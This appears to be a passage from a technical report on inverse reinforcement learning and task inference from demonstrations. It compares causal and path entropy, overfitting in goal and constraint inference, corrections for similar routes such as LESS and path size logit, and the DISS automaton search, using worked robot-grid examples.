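In a deterministic world, the causal and path models agree, and both favour a list of the demonstrated paths over the true task. In Remark 4.4.5 of the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests that this problem is milder in random worlds: moving to domains where causal entropy differs from static entropy "helps mitigate this overfitting". ("Static entropy" has to mean path entropy here.)

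Vazquez-Chanlatte's reasoning is that in a random world, the MAP task must make the agent's actions look like "the only good moves", which means removing paths so that other actions fail. It must also make the agent's actions look safe, which means adding paths so that they still succeed despite random outcomes. In a deterministic world, each action has only one result, so the second requirement disappears. The argument begins with the word "Intuitively" and has no theorem, worked example or experiment to support it.

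### One decision, two tasks

The following example, made up for this report, tests the intuition. Suppose a robot chooses once between two actions. Action a leads straight to the goal with probability 3/4. Otherwise the robot slips onto a detour, which also ends at the goal. Action b never leads to the goal. In the only demonstration, the robot picks a and doesn't slip.

The narrow task accepts only the demonstrated path. The wide task also accepts the detour, so it amounts to "reach the goal". Both tasks use λ = 4.

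In the causal model, *a* is worth 3/4 × 4 = 3 under the narrow task, because a slip counts as failure, and *b* is worth 0. The robot therefore picks *a* with probability e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.953, and the demonstrated path has probability 0.953 × 0.75 = 0.714. Under the wide task, *a* always succeeds and is worth 4, so the robot picks it with probability 0.982. The path then has probability 0.737, which gives the wide task the higher likelihood.

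In the path model, the demonstrated path has a weight of 0.75e⁴. Under the narrow task, the slip has a weight of 0.25 and action b a weight of 1, so the demonstrated path has probability 0.970. Under the wide task, the slip's weight rises to 0.25e⁴ and the demonstrated path's probability falls to 0.737. The demonstrated path is more probable under the narrow task only because the path model changes the odds of slipping. No policy can produce that path more than 75% of the time. An observer who chose the narrow task this way would expect a slip on 0.6% of future trips, when the true rate for a robot that always picks a is 25%.

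The reversal occurs at every positive λ, because the causal model subtracts luck from a path's reward and the path model does not. The narrow task lowers the soft value of the start by 0.97, which raises its score. But it also makes the demonstration lucky, because the robot would have failed if it had slipped. The causal model subtracts 4 − 3 = 1 for that luck, slightly more than the gain. Under the wide task, the robot succeeds whether or not it slips, so there is no luck to subtract.

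Adding paths doesn't always help. If the task also accepted action b, the robot would have no reason to prefer a, and the demonstrated path's probability would fall to 0.375. The example therefore shows both pressures that Vazquez-Chanlatte describes.

The wide task leads by only 0.03 nats per demonstration. It would take 76 demonstrations like this one to make the wide task ten times as likely as the narrow one. No choice of λ raises the lead above 0.08 nats. Under the path model, the narrow task leads by much more, 0.28 nats.

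### Fixed λ or fixed p?

Now suppose the observer tunes λ separately for each task so that the satisfaction probability p is 0.7 for both. To complete the narrow task 70% of the time, the robot must pick a with probability 0.7/0.75 = 0.933, and the demonstrated path then has probability 0.700. For the wide task, it needs to pick a with probability only 0.7, which gives the path a probability of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The path model gives the same two figures, so the demonstrated path is more probable under the narrow task in both models.

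Fixing p removes the benefit because it assumes a different robot for each task. To reach p = 0.7, the causal model needs a λ of 3.52 on the narrow task but only 0.85 on the wide one. This compares a careful robot on a hard task with a careless robot on an easy one, and the model of the careful robot predicts the demonstration better.

This holds far beyond the example. A demonstration that satisfies a task is one of the ways to succeed at it, so its probability can't exceed p. A task that contains only that path reaches this limit exactly. **If p is the same for every task, no task that accepts a single demonstration can fit it better than the demonstration itself, whichever entropy the observer maximises.**

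The argument assumes that the robot can complete the memorised task with probability p, which may be impossible in a random world. The robot slips a quarter of the time, so it can't complete the narrow task with p = 0.9. Causal entropy therefore prevents overfitting if the observer rejects tasks that can't reach the assumed p. The same test wouldn't reject the narrow task under the path model, which can reach any p by changing the odds. Even with causal entropy, an observer who doesn't reject the narrow task and raises λ as far as possible will again favour that task.

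The observer could also set p to the share of demonstrations that satisfy each task, which is 100% for both. Then λ grows without limit and the causal model gives a tie.

The table shows the probability of the demonstrated path in each case:

| What the observer fixes | Causal, narrow | Causal, wide | Path, narrow | Path, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 4 | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.970 | 0.737 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.525 | 0.700 | 0.525 |
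| p = 0.9, or as close as possible | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| p = observed share (100%) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

Only the first row favours the wide task, and the sources differ on which row applies. The argument in Remark 4.4.5 that likelihood overfits assumes the same p for both tasks, but in this example the reduction in overfitting that the remark suggests appears only when both tasks have the same λ. The thesis's search experiments, which use one or two demonstrations, set λ to 10 for every task. In the two experiments described earlier, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead fixed p, at the observed share of successes or at 0.9.

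A fixed λ is a reasonable assumption if success matters equally in every task. It implies that the robot succeeds less often at harder tasks, which is more plausible than equal success at all of them. However, the right value of λ is unknown, and one or two demonstrations aren't enough to determine it.

### Memorised choices

Even with λ fixed, the causal model can prefer a memorised task to the true one. Suppose a robot makes ten moves with four possible actions each, and on every move there is a 1/32 chance that a gust sends it to a different square. It gives one demonstration, in which it reaches the charger without meeting a gust. A robot acting at random would reach the charger 1% of the time. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that gusts never change the robot's chances of reaching it. With λ = 10, as in the thesis, the log likelihoods relative to random action are as follows,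 in nats:

| Task | Causal model | Path model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Repeat the path exactly | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Repeat the ten choices, whatever the wind does | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Repeat the path until a gust strikes, then do anything | 11.5 | 4.6 |

Causal entropy reduces the advantage of memorising the path. The path model makes "repeat the path exactly" about 220 times as likely as the true task, while the causal model makes it about 70 times as likely. Stronger wind would reduce this advantage further. With a gust on one move in four, the memorised path would score 4.7 in the causal model, almost the same as the true task.

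But the observer can memorise the robot's ten choices instead of its path. A gust can't stop the robot from repeating those choices, so repeating them isn't risky and the causal model has no luck to subtract. The score stays at 10.0 however strong the wind is.

The last task in the table is absurd, yet no possible task fits the demonstration better under the causal model at this λ. It rejects every alternative to the robot's choices, which makes those choices look like the only good moves. It also accepts everything that could follow a gust, which makes the choices look as safe as possible. The two pressures in Remark 4.4.5 therefore conflict only if the class of tasks is too limited to treat other choices and other gusts separately. An observer who allows every set of paths has no such limit. Adding paths to make an action look safe doesn't necessarily add the paths that belong to the true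 task.

In a later chapter of the thesis, which uses the causal model throughout, Vazquez-Chanlatte also calls it "a real concern" that minimising only the demonstrations' surprisal would overfit when the class of tasks is very expressive.

### When the demonstrations include the slips

The pressure to add paths to a task comes from slips that could have happened but are missing from the demonstrations. If slips appear at their true rates, luck averages to zero under every task. The scores of two tasks that accept all the demonstrations then differ only through the soft value of the start state. If one task contains the other, the smaller task has the lower soft value, so it again scores higher at a fixed λ.

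A similar result exists for constraint inference, where the observer knows the agent's reward and tries to infer which states or actions are forbidden. For example, a driver may want to arrive quickly but have to keep a minimum distance from other cars. Tightening a constraint is like narrowing a task, and an observer overfits by concluding that everything the agent didn't do is forbidden.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, used causal entropy to infer constraints in worlds where actions have random outcomes. Each constraint forbids actions whose chance of leading to a given state exceeds a threshold. McPherson et al. conclude that lowering a threshold never reduces the likelihood, so the observer should always choose the lowest threshold that allows every demonstration. If this always held, causal entropy would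 give the observer no reason to choose looser constraints.

There are exceptions, because their formula for the probability of a demonstration uses the *expected* reward and has no term for luck. The formula is accurate on average, when slips occur at their true rates, but not for every demonstration. Suppose a slip would take the robot to a square with two equally good actions, and a tighter constraint forbids one of them. This lowers the value of the square and of any action that risks slipping there. If the robot takes such an action and doesn't slip, the tighter constraint makes its choice less probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte's second pressure therefore applies to constraints too. It is strongest when there are few demonstrations, which is also when overfitting is most severe, and it fades as the demonstrations come to represent the full range of slips.

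McPherson and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world, where the agent could move in eight directions and slipped in a random other direction with probability 0.1. Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever raises the likelihood most. By the fifth step it had recovered the true constraints, but the sixth constraint it added was wrong and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The gains in likelihood had already dropped off after the fourth step, so stopping the algorithm when gains became small could have prevented the error. Causal entropy did not prevent it, and because the test included no path model, we can't tell from it whether causal entropy made such errors rarer.

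In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call it a trivial solution to forbid every state that the demonstrations don't cover. The direct remedy in their survey is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. They classify entropy, whether causal or over whole paths, as only indirect regularisation, because it acts on the predicted policy and affects the constraints only through that policy.

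### Experiments in random environments

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) made the most extensive comparison of the two entropies in constraint inference, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns a cost function for forbidden behaviour and a policy that avoids that behaviour. The policy maximises the known reward plus β times its causal entropy, while matching the features of the demonstrations. They compared the method with two others based on path entropy and with GACL, which trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from the learner's own.

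In the grid world, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden squares. It loses a point for every step, and with a set probability, a move to a random neighbouring square replaces its chosen action. As this probability rose from zero to above 0.4, the causal method's reward fell slightly and its constraint violations rose slightly. The two path-entropy methods deteriorated much more. GACL earned the highest rewards but also broke the constraints most often. Each result is an average over five runs.

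The causal method also performed best by a large margin in a driving task based on recordings of German highways, where the other cars behave unpredictably. No method could eliminate violations in this task, because some recordings begin with the car already breaking the rule.

These results support using causal entropy in random environments, but they don't isolate its effect. The simulated robots in the same study move deterministically, so the choice between causal and path entropy should make no difference. Yet the causal method did better than the path-entropy methods on four of the five robots. Other features of the method must therefore matter, such as pretraining part of its cost network. When Baert and colleagues left this step out, the share of time a swimming robot spent violating its constraint rose from 0.2% to 22%.

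The experiments by Baert and colleagues don't measure overfitting. They report the learned policy's reward and how often it breaks the true constraints, both of which can get worse for many other reasons, including a wrong model of the environment's randomness. To measure overfitting, one would compare how well the inferred constraints predict the demonstrations with how well they predict new behaviour, and repeat this with different numbers of demonstrations. The researchers used 10 to 50 demonstrations per environment and did not vary the number within any environment.

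The closest they came was a transfer test, in which they used the cost function learned from a four-legged robot to train two others, one with two disabled legs and one that was a simple moving point. The causal method did slightly better than one of the path-entropy methods and much better than the other. This tests whether the learned constraints generalise, but again with robots that move deterministically.

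They do mention overfitting when they vary β, the weight on causal entropy. The table shows four of the five robots:

| β | Reward, ant | Reward, half-cheetah | Violation rate, swimmer | Violation rate, pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5,985 | 3,895 | 33% | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 7,338 | 4,085 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 6,057 | 3,499 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 6,228 | 2,377 | 11% | 17% |

In 2023, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues wrote that overfitting to the demonstrations could explain a drop in performance. In a longer version published later under the same title, they stated that the method overfits when β is too small. The figures in the table are the same in both versions, so the firmer wording doesn't reflect new evidence from this test. The poor results at the lowest β are consistent with overfitting, but the test compares different amounts of causal entropy, not causal entropy with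 path entropy.

The longer version also separates the two benefits, crediting entropy in general with preventing overfitting and causal entropy with handling random environments. This claim is more cautious than Vazquez-Chanlatte's and fits the experiments better.

### Why a prior is still needed

Causal entropy removes one cause of overfitting, the extra credit the path model gives a narrow task for lucky outcomes. With λ fixed and few demonstrations, this can reverse a ranking, as in the one-decision example. But no experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Seshia, McPherson or Baert and their colleagues tests whether causal entropy makes inferred goals better at predicting new behaviour.

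In the ten-move example, a description-length prior can prevent the memorising of individual demonstrations, which causal entropy can't. Naming ten choices among four actions takes 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.9 nats, while no task can gain more than 11.5 nats over random action from a demonstration without gusts. At full prior strength, memorising such demonstrations one by one therefore always adds more description length than it gains. If "reach the charger" takes 10 nats to describe, as in the previous section, its gain of 4.6 nats per demonstration exceeds its description length after three demonstrations.

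## How is probability divided among alternative paths?

Suppose a robot can reach a charger by three equally good routes. One is direct, and the other two share a road before forking. Without wind, the causal and path models both give each route a probability of 1/3, because the shared road's soft value includes the ln 2 bonus described earlier. Ziebart and colleagues used a similar example in 2008 to criticise two earlier methods, which give the direct route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. But if the forked routes are nearly identical, the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 split may be the better prediction.

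### Splitting at every junction

The two earlier methods, one by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and one by Neu and Szepesvári (2007), make the probability of an action proportional to e^Q*, where Q* is the total reward the agent would collect by taking that action and acting optimally from then on. Q* counts only the best route beyond a junction, so both roads out of the start have the same value and each gets 1/2. One of the roads then forks, and its two routes share that 1/2.

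Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from the literature on conditional random fields. A route competes only with the alternatives at each junction, not with routes that branched off earlier, so it loses probability at every junction it passes. A worse route can therefore be more probable than a better one. If each forked route has a reward 0.5 higher than the direct route, the 2007 rule still gives the direct route a probability of 0.38 and each forked route 0.31. Soft values give the direct route 0.23 and each forked route 0.38.

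The rule's predictions also depend on the direction of travel. On the way back from the charger, the three routes start on three separate roads, so the rule gives each a probability of 1/3.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on 7,403 Pittsburgh taxi trips held out from training. On average, their model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the 2007 rule. The average log probability of a trip rose from −7.91 to −6.85, which makes a typical trip nearly three times as probable if the logarithms are natural. Soft values improved the probabilities much more than they improved the choice of a single best route.

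### When two routes are really one

Now suppose the two forked routes share 99% of their length and split only to pass a tree on either side. Soft values still give each route a probability of 1/3, so the model predicts that the robot takes the shared road with probability 2/3. With nine ways around the tree, that probability would be 9/10.

If k actions do the same thing and one other action is equally good, the k copies together get probability k/(k + 1). Causal entropy includes the uncertainty about which copy the agent picks, even though all the copies lead to the same outcome.

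The Luce choice axiom from mathematical psychology underlies this division of probability. It implies that each option has a positive value v, and that a person picks an option with probability equal to its v divided by the sum of all the v's. Soft values follow this rule with v = e^Q. The ratio between two options' probabilities then doesn't depend on what else is available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

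The standard counterexample to Luce's rule is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's rule keeps the car and the blue bus equally likely, and the red bus must match the blue one, so each gets 1/3. The probability of driving therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but one would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this problem with duplicates in 1960.

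In the economic reading of soft values, the fault comes from assuming that each option has its own independent shock. A commuter who dislikes the blue bus today will probably dislike the red one too. *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium* (2026) makes the same point about overlapping roads. Transport researchers often use recursive logit, which applies the soft Bellman equations to a road network. It models the choice of one road at a time, but *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that it is equivalent to an ordinary logit model over all possible paths, so it has the same problem.

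The 2007 rule assigns the more sensible probabilities to the tree's routes, but only by accident. It would also assign 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if the shared road were ten metres long and the branches ten kilometres. A proper correction has to depend on how much the routes overlap.

### Weighting the entropy

Tien Mai, Kennard Chan and Patrick Jaillet repair causal entropy itself in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace −log π in the objective with −log G(π | s), where G can differ between states. Their closed-form solution requires G to be a power of π, up to a factor that depends only on the state. In the simplest version, the observer maximises

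E[Σₜ μ(Sₜ) × (−log π(Aₜ | Sₜ))]

subject to the usual constraint that the expected reward matches the demonstrations. Each state has a weight μ(s), which sets how much randomness there counts. The soft value becomes

V(s) = μ(s) log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)).

Q still averages over the wind, so the model doesn't reward luck. With μ = 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary causal model.

If we change μ only at the fork, the bonus there is μ ln 2 instead of ln 2, and the two forked routes have a combined probability of 2^μ/(1 + 2^μ). This is 2/3 at μ = 1 and 0.59 at μ = 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as μ approaches zero.

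The weight also affects how much probability each route loses when another improves. At μ = 0.5, making one forked route more attractive takes more probability from the other forked route than from the direct one. In an example by Mai, Chan and Jaillet, one forked route and the direct route start out equally likely. Raising the reward of the other forked route's branch from −4 to 0 makes the first forked route less than 0.4 times as likely as the direct one. Under the causal model, the two stay equally likely.

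As a side effect, a low μ makes the robot more decisive at the fork. If one branch is better by 0.5, μ = 0.1 sends 99% of the traffic down that branch. The worst-case guarantee now covers a loss that multiplies each action's surprisal by μ(s), so the model no longer guarantees the shortest worst-case code for the robot's actions.

Mai, Chan and Jaillet tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links. They let μ depend on the number of roads into and out of each link and on a measure of overlap. The log likelihood of the test trips rose from −566 to −523, which makes each trip about 12% more probable on average. The most likely route matched 89.3% of the driven route, up from 87.6%. The gain per trip was larger on the test trips than on the training trips, so the extra parameters don't seem to have caused overfitting.

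The gain was much larger in a windy five-by-five grid, where the test log likelihood rose from −533 to −242. But the demonstrations there came from an optimal policy, which does not depend on overlap. Each square also had its own μ, so the gain probably came from the model's ability to predict less random choices.

### Measuring similarity

Other corrections measure overlap directly. *Path size logit* multiplies each route's e^reward by a path size, which counts a stretch of road used by n routes as 1/n of its length. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses this correction. If the shared road makes up a fraction s of each forked route, each forked route has a path size of 1 − s/2 and the direct route has a path size of 1, so the direct route's probability is 1/(3 − s). The method needs a list of candidate routes in advance, and its estimates can be sensitive to which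 routes are listed.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, apply a similar idea to any trajectory, such as the movement of a robot arm:

P(path) ∝ e^R(path) / Σ similarity(path, other path).

The sum runs over all paths, including the path itself, so similar paths share probability. Two paths are similar if their features are close, and a bandwidth parameter sets how close they have to be. The formula softens an earlier rule in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it.

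If the two forked routes have a similarity of s to each other and none to the direct route, the direct route gets a probability of (1 + s)/(3 + s). The table shows the direct route's probability under each method. The weights μ = 1 − s are only an illustration, since an observer would normally learn them from data.

| Overlap or similarity s | Soft values | Weighted entropy, μ = 1 − s | Path size logit | LESS |
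|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A road closure could show whether soft values or one of the repairs is right. If one branch closes, every column predicts an even split between the two remaining routes. Under soft values, traffic on the direct route would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, but under the repairs it would hardly change if the overlap was nearly complete. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, recommend testing models by how travellers switch routes, but find that evidence from interventions is still limited.

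Bobu and colleagues ran a small version of this test in reverse, by adding routes. They showed people online a grid with one route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% chose the left. A separate group of 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the first, and 41% of them chose the left. For this second group, Luce's rule predicts 23% and LESS predicts 47.5%. The result is good evidence against Luce's rule in this setting but weaker evidence for LESS, because with 37 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%.

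LESS assigns probabilities to whole trajectories and has no term for random transitions. In a windy world, it would therefore need the same correction as the path model. The weighted entropy of Mai, Chan and Jaillet already handles random transitions correctly.

Several papers from 2026 develop *perturbed utility route choice*, which treats a traveller's probability as a flow through the road network. It chooses the flow that maximises total utility minus a penalty for concentrating the flow on few roads. If the penalty for each road is its length times the square of its flow, the direct route gets (1 + s)/(3 + s), the same as under LESS, but the modeller doesn't have to list the routes or define their similarity.

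This model can give a road exactly zero flow. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) notes that the likelihood is zero if a traveller uses such a road. *Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice* (2026) discusses a loss function that still works in this case. The loss function helps with fitting weights, but Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and a single turn onto a road with zero flow under a candidate goal would permanently rule out that goal.

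### Merging duplicate actions

Vazquez-Chanlatte merges actions that have exactly the same result. The thesis's search for tasks assumes that different actions lead to different results, so duplicates can cause errors. For example, the search might mark a path as a failure because its last action differs from the demonstrated one, even though both actions do the same thing.

To fix this, the thesis initially treats all actions at a given point in a demonstration as equivalent. The search separates two actions only when it tries a task that gives them different soft values. Checking every possible task could take too long, so the thesis uses only the tasks tried so far. In the corner of the grid, for example, pushing up and pushing left both leave the robot where it is. Any task that depends only on the squares visited gives these two actions the same soft value, so the search continues to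 treat them as equivalent.

If the behaviour model also counts each merged group as one option, k copies of an action get the same total probability as a single copy. But this works only for exact duplicates. If the two sides of the tree differ in even one task, they count as two full options again. The thesis describes this procedure but doesn't test it.

### Evidence for the wrong goal

Duplicates affect goal inference by changing the random satisfaction probability q. Suppose the robot starts in the corner and makes one move without wind. Two of its four actions leave it there, so the task "stay in the corner" has q = 1/2. With p = 0.9, staying is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under this task as under random action. The task "move right" has q = 1/4, so moving right is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 times as probable under that task as under random action.

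If the observer merges the two actions that do nothing, the robot has three options and both ratios are 2.7. Counting them separately makes staying look more likely to happen by chance, which weakens the evidence that the robot wants to stay and strengthens the evidence for any other move. After five demonstrations of staying, an observer who counts them separately has understated the evidence that the robot wants to stay by a factor of 7.6.

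The correct count depends on what a robot without a goal would do. If it would press one of four buttons at random, q = 1/2 is correct. But the number of copies often depends on arbitrary modelling choices. For example, an observer might describe a steering wheel with one setting for left and four slightly different settings for right. A robot without a goal would then turn right with probability q = 0.8, so a right turn provides almost no evidence of a goal.

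Estimates of numerical rewards can be distorted in a similar way. Suppose a robot is indifferent between the three routes to the charger but treats the forked pair as one option, so it takes the unforked route 1/2 of the time and each forked route 1/4 of the time. An observer who fits the causal model with a separate reward for each route will conclude that the robot values each forked route ln 2 ≈ 0.69 less than the unforked one.

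Bobu and colleagues explain that an observer using Luce's rule learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths, and too much from one that resembles few. In their simulations, an observer using either Luce's rule or LESS inferred goals better when the same rule had generated the demonstrations. Correcting for similarity therefore helps only if the demonstrator treats similar paths as one option.

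They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. There are too many possible trajectories to add up, so the observer compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results from one sample to the next, as long as the samples contained no more than 100 trajectories. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the other method. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

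Copies can even change which option looks best when rewards are learned from comparisons, as they often are for language models. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which three groups of people compare answers a, b and c. Answer a wins 54% of its comparisons on average and b wins 50%. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead, at 55% to 51%, because b beats c more often than a does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that standard reward learning ranks answers in much the same way, and that a suitably weighted training loss makes it robust to near copies.

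Merging similar paths can also reduce overfitting. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 100 paths reach the goal, a list of the demonstrated path fits one demonstration better than the true task does, by ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. Suppose the 20 routes form four groups of five near copies, and the observer records only which group the robot used. The list can then specify only a group, so its advantage falls to ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats. The reduction is the same for causal and path entropy because it comes from describing the demonstrations less precisely. But the observer can no longer learn rules that distinguish routes within a group, such as the rule about drying off if one of the five routes crosses water.

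## How can paths not taken guide the search for a task?

The causal model can score any task, but an observer first has to find tasks worth scoring. In 2019, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open whether one could systematically change a task to make the demonstrations more likely. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, DISS, in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), and Vazquez-Chanlatte refined it in the thesis. At each step, DISS looks through the paths the robot could have taken but didn't, to find the one that most needs explaining.

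### Tasks as automata

The candidate tasks are deterministic finite automata. Each automaton moves between a finite number of states as it reads the colours of the squares on a path. The path completes the task if the automaton ends in an accepting state. "Reach a charger and avoid lava" needs three states: not yet recharged, recharged, and a failure state that the automaton enters on red and never leaves. The drying rule adds a fourth state for a wet robot. From that state, yellow leads to the failure state and brown leads back to the initial state.

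There are infinitely many automata, and the observer doesn't know in advance what the robot has to remember. An automaton also can't change by a tiny amount, so there is no gradient to follow. Earlier methods listed candidates one by one or made random changes and kept the helpful ones. DISS instead computes a gradient for the soft values of the paths not taken, which do vary smoothly.

### Where other paths leave the demonstrations

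DISS first merges the demonstrations into a prefix tree, in which demonstrations that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. Some points in the tree are choices by the robot and others are chance events. Every path not demonstrated follows the tree for a while and then leaves it at a point called its pivot.

Suppose the robot on the earlier two-by-two grid starts in the water, goes up to the drying square and then right to the charger, without meeting a gust. The tree is a single line with four pivots. The robot could have taken the other action at each of the two choices, and a gust could have struck on each of the two moves.

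Each pivot has a value that summarizes everything beyond it. At a choice, the pivot value is the log-sum-exp of the soft values of the untaken actions. At a chance event, it is the average soft value of the outcomes that the demonstrations don't contain. Adding a path to the task raises the value of the pivot where that path leaves the tree, and removing the path lowers that value. Together with the wind's probabilities, the pivot values determine how likely the modelled robot is to take each demonstrated action.

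### Two instructions

The observer can therefore calculate how the surprisal of the demonstrations, h, would respond to a small change in the value Vₖ of pivot k:

∂h/∂Vₖ = Σ n × (p_before − p_after).

The sum runs over the robot's choices in the tree, and n is the number of demonstrations that contain the choice. The probability that the modelled robot follows the tree to k and leaves the tree there is p_before if it starts just before the choice, and p_after if it starts just after the demonstrated action.

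Suppose the current candidate on the small grid is "recharge", with λ = 10. As before, the model then gives each first move a probability of 1/2. The gradients are:

| Pivot | Gradient |
|---|---|
| First choice: go right instead | +0.50 |
| First move: a gust strikes | −0.016 |
| Second choice: go up instead | +0.00003 |
| Second move: a gust strikes | −0.015 |

When the gradient is positive, lowering the pivot's value would make the demonstration less surprising, so the search makes untaken actions less valuable by removing successful paths that begin with them. When the gradient is negative, raising the pivot's value would have that effect, so the search makes untaken outcomes of chance more valuable by adding paths that pass through them. For example, if the robot could still have succeeded after a gust, its action was less risky. The search uses the same two pressures that underlie the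 thesis's claim about overfitting.

The first choice has by far the largest gradient. The task "recharge" doesn't explain why the robot didn't go right and then up, which is just as quick. DISS tentatively labels this path as failing the true task. If the path does fail, the probability of the robot's first move rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999.

The second instruction is less reliable. A gust on the first move leaves the robot in the water with one move left, so it can't complete either "recharge" or "dry off, then recharge". The gradient still points toward counting such a path as a success. The second instruction does help in the earlier one-decision example. Starting from the narrow task with λ = 4, the gradient for a slip is −0.012, and counting the detour as a success turns the narrow task into the wide one.

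### From a shortcut to a rule

Vazquez-Chanlatte illustrates the method with the unfinished demonstration from the first section, in which the robot slips into the water, visits a brown square and heads downward. The observer starts with the candidate task "reach a charger and avoid lava".

Under this candidate, the trip to the brown square is unnecessary, because a shorter route leads from the water straight to a charger. With a horizon of 15 steps, the gradient is largest where the robot passes up that shortcut. DISS samples a path, such as the shortcut, that leaves the tree there and satisfies the candidate, and labels it a failure.

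The unfinished end of the demonstration is also a pivot. The demonstration is less surprising if its likely continuation, from the brown square to a charger, counts as a success. The observer now has two labelled colour sequences:

- water, recharge: failure
- water, dry, recharge: success

If going straight to a charger without touching water also counts as a success, the automaton needs memory. After the robot touches water, the automaton has to treat yellow differently until the robot reaches brown. The rule "dry off first" is one of the simplest automata that do this. The observer never had to specify "wet" as a relevant feature, because the automaton had to distinguish a wet robot from a dry one to fit the labels.

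### The search loop

DISS repeats three steps:

1. **Candidate sampler.** Find small automata that agree with the current labels, and draw one of them at random, with smaller automata more likely.
2. **Surprisal-guided sampler.** Compute the causal model for that automaton, choose a pivot with a large gradient, and draw a likely path that leaves the tree there. If the gradient is positive, the path must be one that the automaton accepts, and it gets the label "failure". If the gradient is negative, the path must be one that the automaton rejects, and it gets the label "success".
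3. **Example buffer.** Decide which labels to keep for the next round.

In the experiments, the first step uses a logic solver to list 20 automata that fit the labels, beginning with the smallest. In the second step, a temperature β controls how strongly large gradients attract the search. At β = 1/500, one of the settings in the 2021 paper, the sampler would practically always pick the first choice on the small grid. At infinite β, it would pick pivots at random. (The paper's formula has a minus sign that would favour the *smallest* gradients, which the thesis corrects.)

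The buffer is necessary because the labels are guesses, and some are wrong, as happened with the gust on the small grid. Each candidate task is an automaton with a score called its energy. This is the sum introduced earlier, the demonstrations' surprisal plus θ times the automaton's size.

The search always accepts a candidate with lower energy than the current one. It accepts a candidate whose energy is higher by d with probability e^(−d/T). The temperature T starts at 101 and falls by 1 with each iteration, so the search becomes less likely to accept worse candidates over time. This technique, simulated annealing, helps a search escape from solutions that are only locally good. The thesis version also drops labels at random, with probability 1/20, and returns to one of the better earlier sets of labels every 30 iterations.

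The annealing probably does little in the early rounds. In an early version of the 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues plot the lowest energy found so far, and all the values lie between 18 and 30. At iteration 15, when T is 86, the search would accept a candidate whose energy is 12 higher, the full range of those values, with probability 0.87. The labels and the periodic returns to good ones must therefore provide most of the guidance.

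### Why not simply minimise surprisal?

DISS uses the gradient only to choose the next path to label, and then looks for a small automaton that agrees with the labels. Vazquez-Chanlatte does not use the gradient to push the surprisal as low as it will go, because automata are expressive enough to fit the demonstrations and nothing else. The first instruction applies to every alternative the robot passed up, so an observer who always followed it would remove them all.

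A small automaton generalises from each label. Once "water, recharge" is labelled a failure, every path with that colour sequence fails, wherever it runs on the grid. The experiments strengthen this effect by deleting white squares from the labelled examples and merging repeats of a colour. Because the automata read colours rather than positions, they can't overfit by listing individual paths, the worst kind of overfitting in the earlier examples.

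An automaton can still list colour sequences. One that accepts only "recharge" and "water, dry, recharge" needs five states and 13 transitions between different states, while the true task needs four states and eight such transitions. At the thesis's weight of θ = 1/50, the larger automaton would add only about one nat to the energy. The sampler's bias toward small automata therefore protects against such lists more than the size term in the score does.

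### Two searches on one grid

The experiments use the same eight-by-eight grid and the full task from the first section, with a slip probability of 1/32, a horizon of 15 steps and λ = 10 for every candidate. One demonstration goes directly to a charger, and the other is the trip through the water.

In the *monolithic* variant, the observer sees both demonstrations in full and considers any automaton over the four colours. In the *incremental* variant, the observer sees only the unfinished trip through the water but already knows that the robot must recharge and avoid lava. For this variant, the thesis also supplies two examples of success. The observer is not told in either variant whether a demonstration succeeded.

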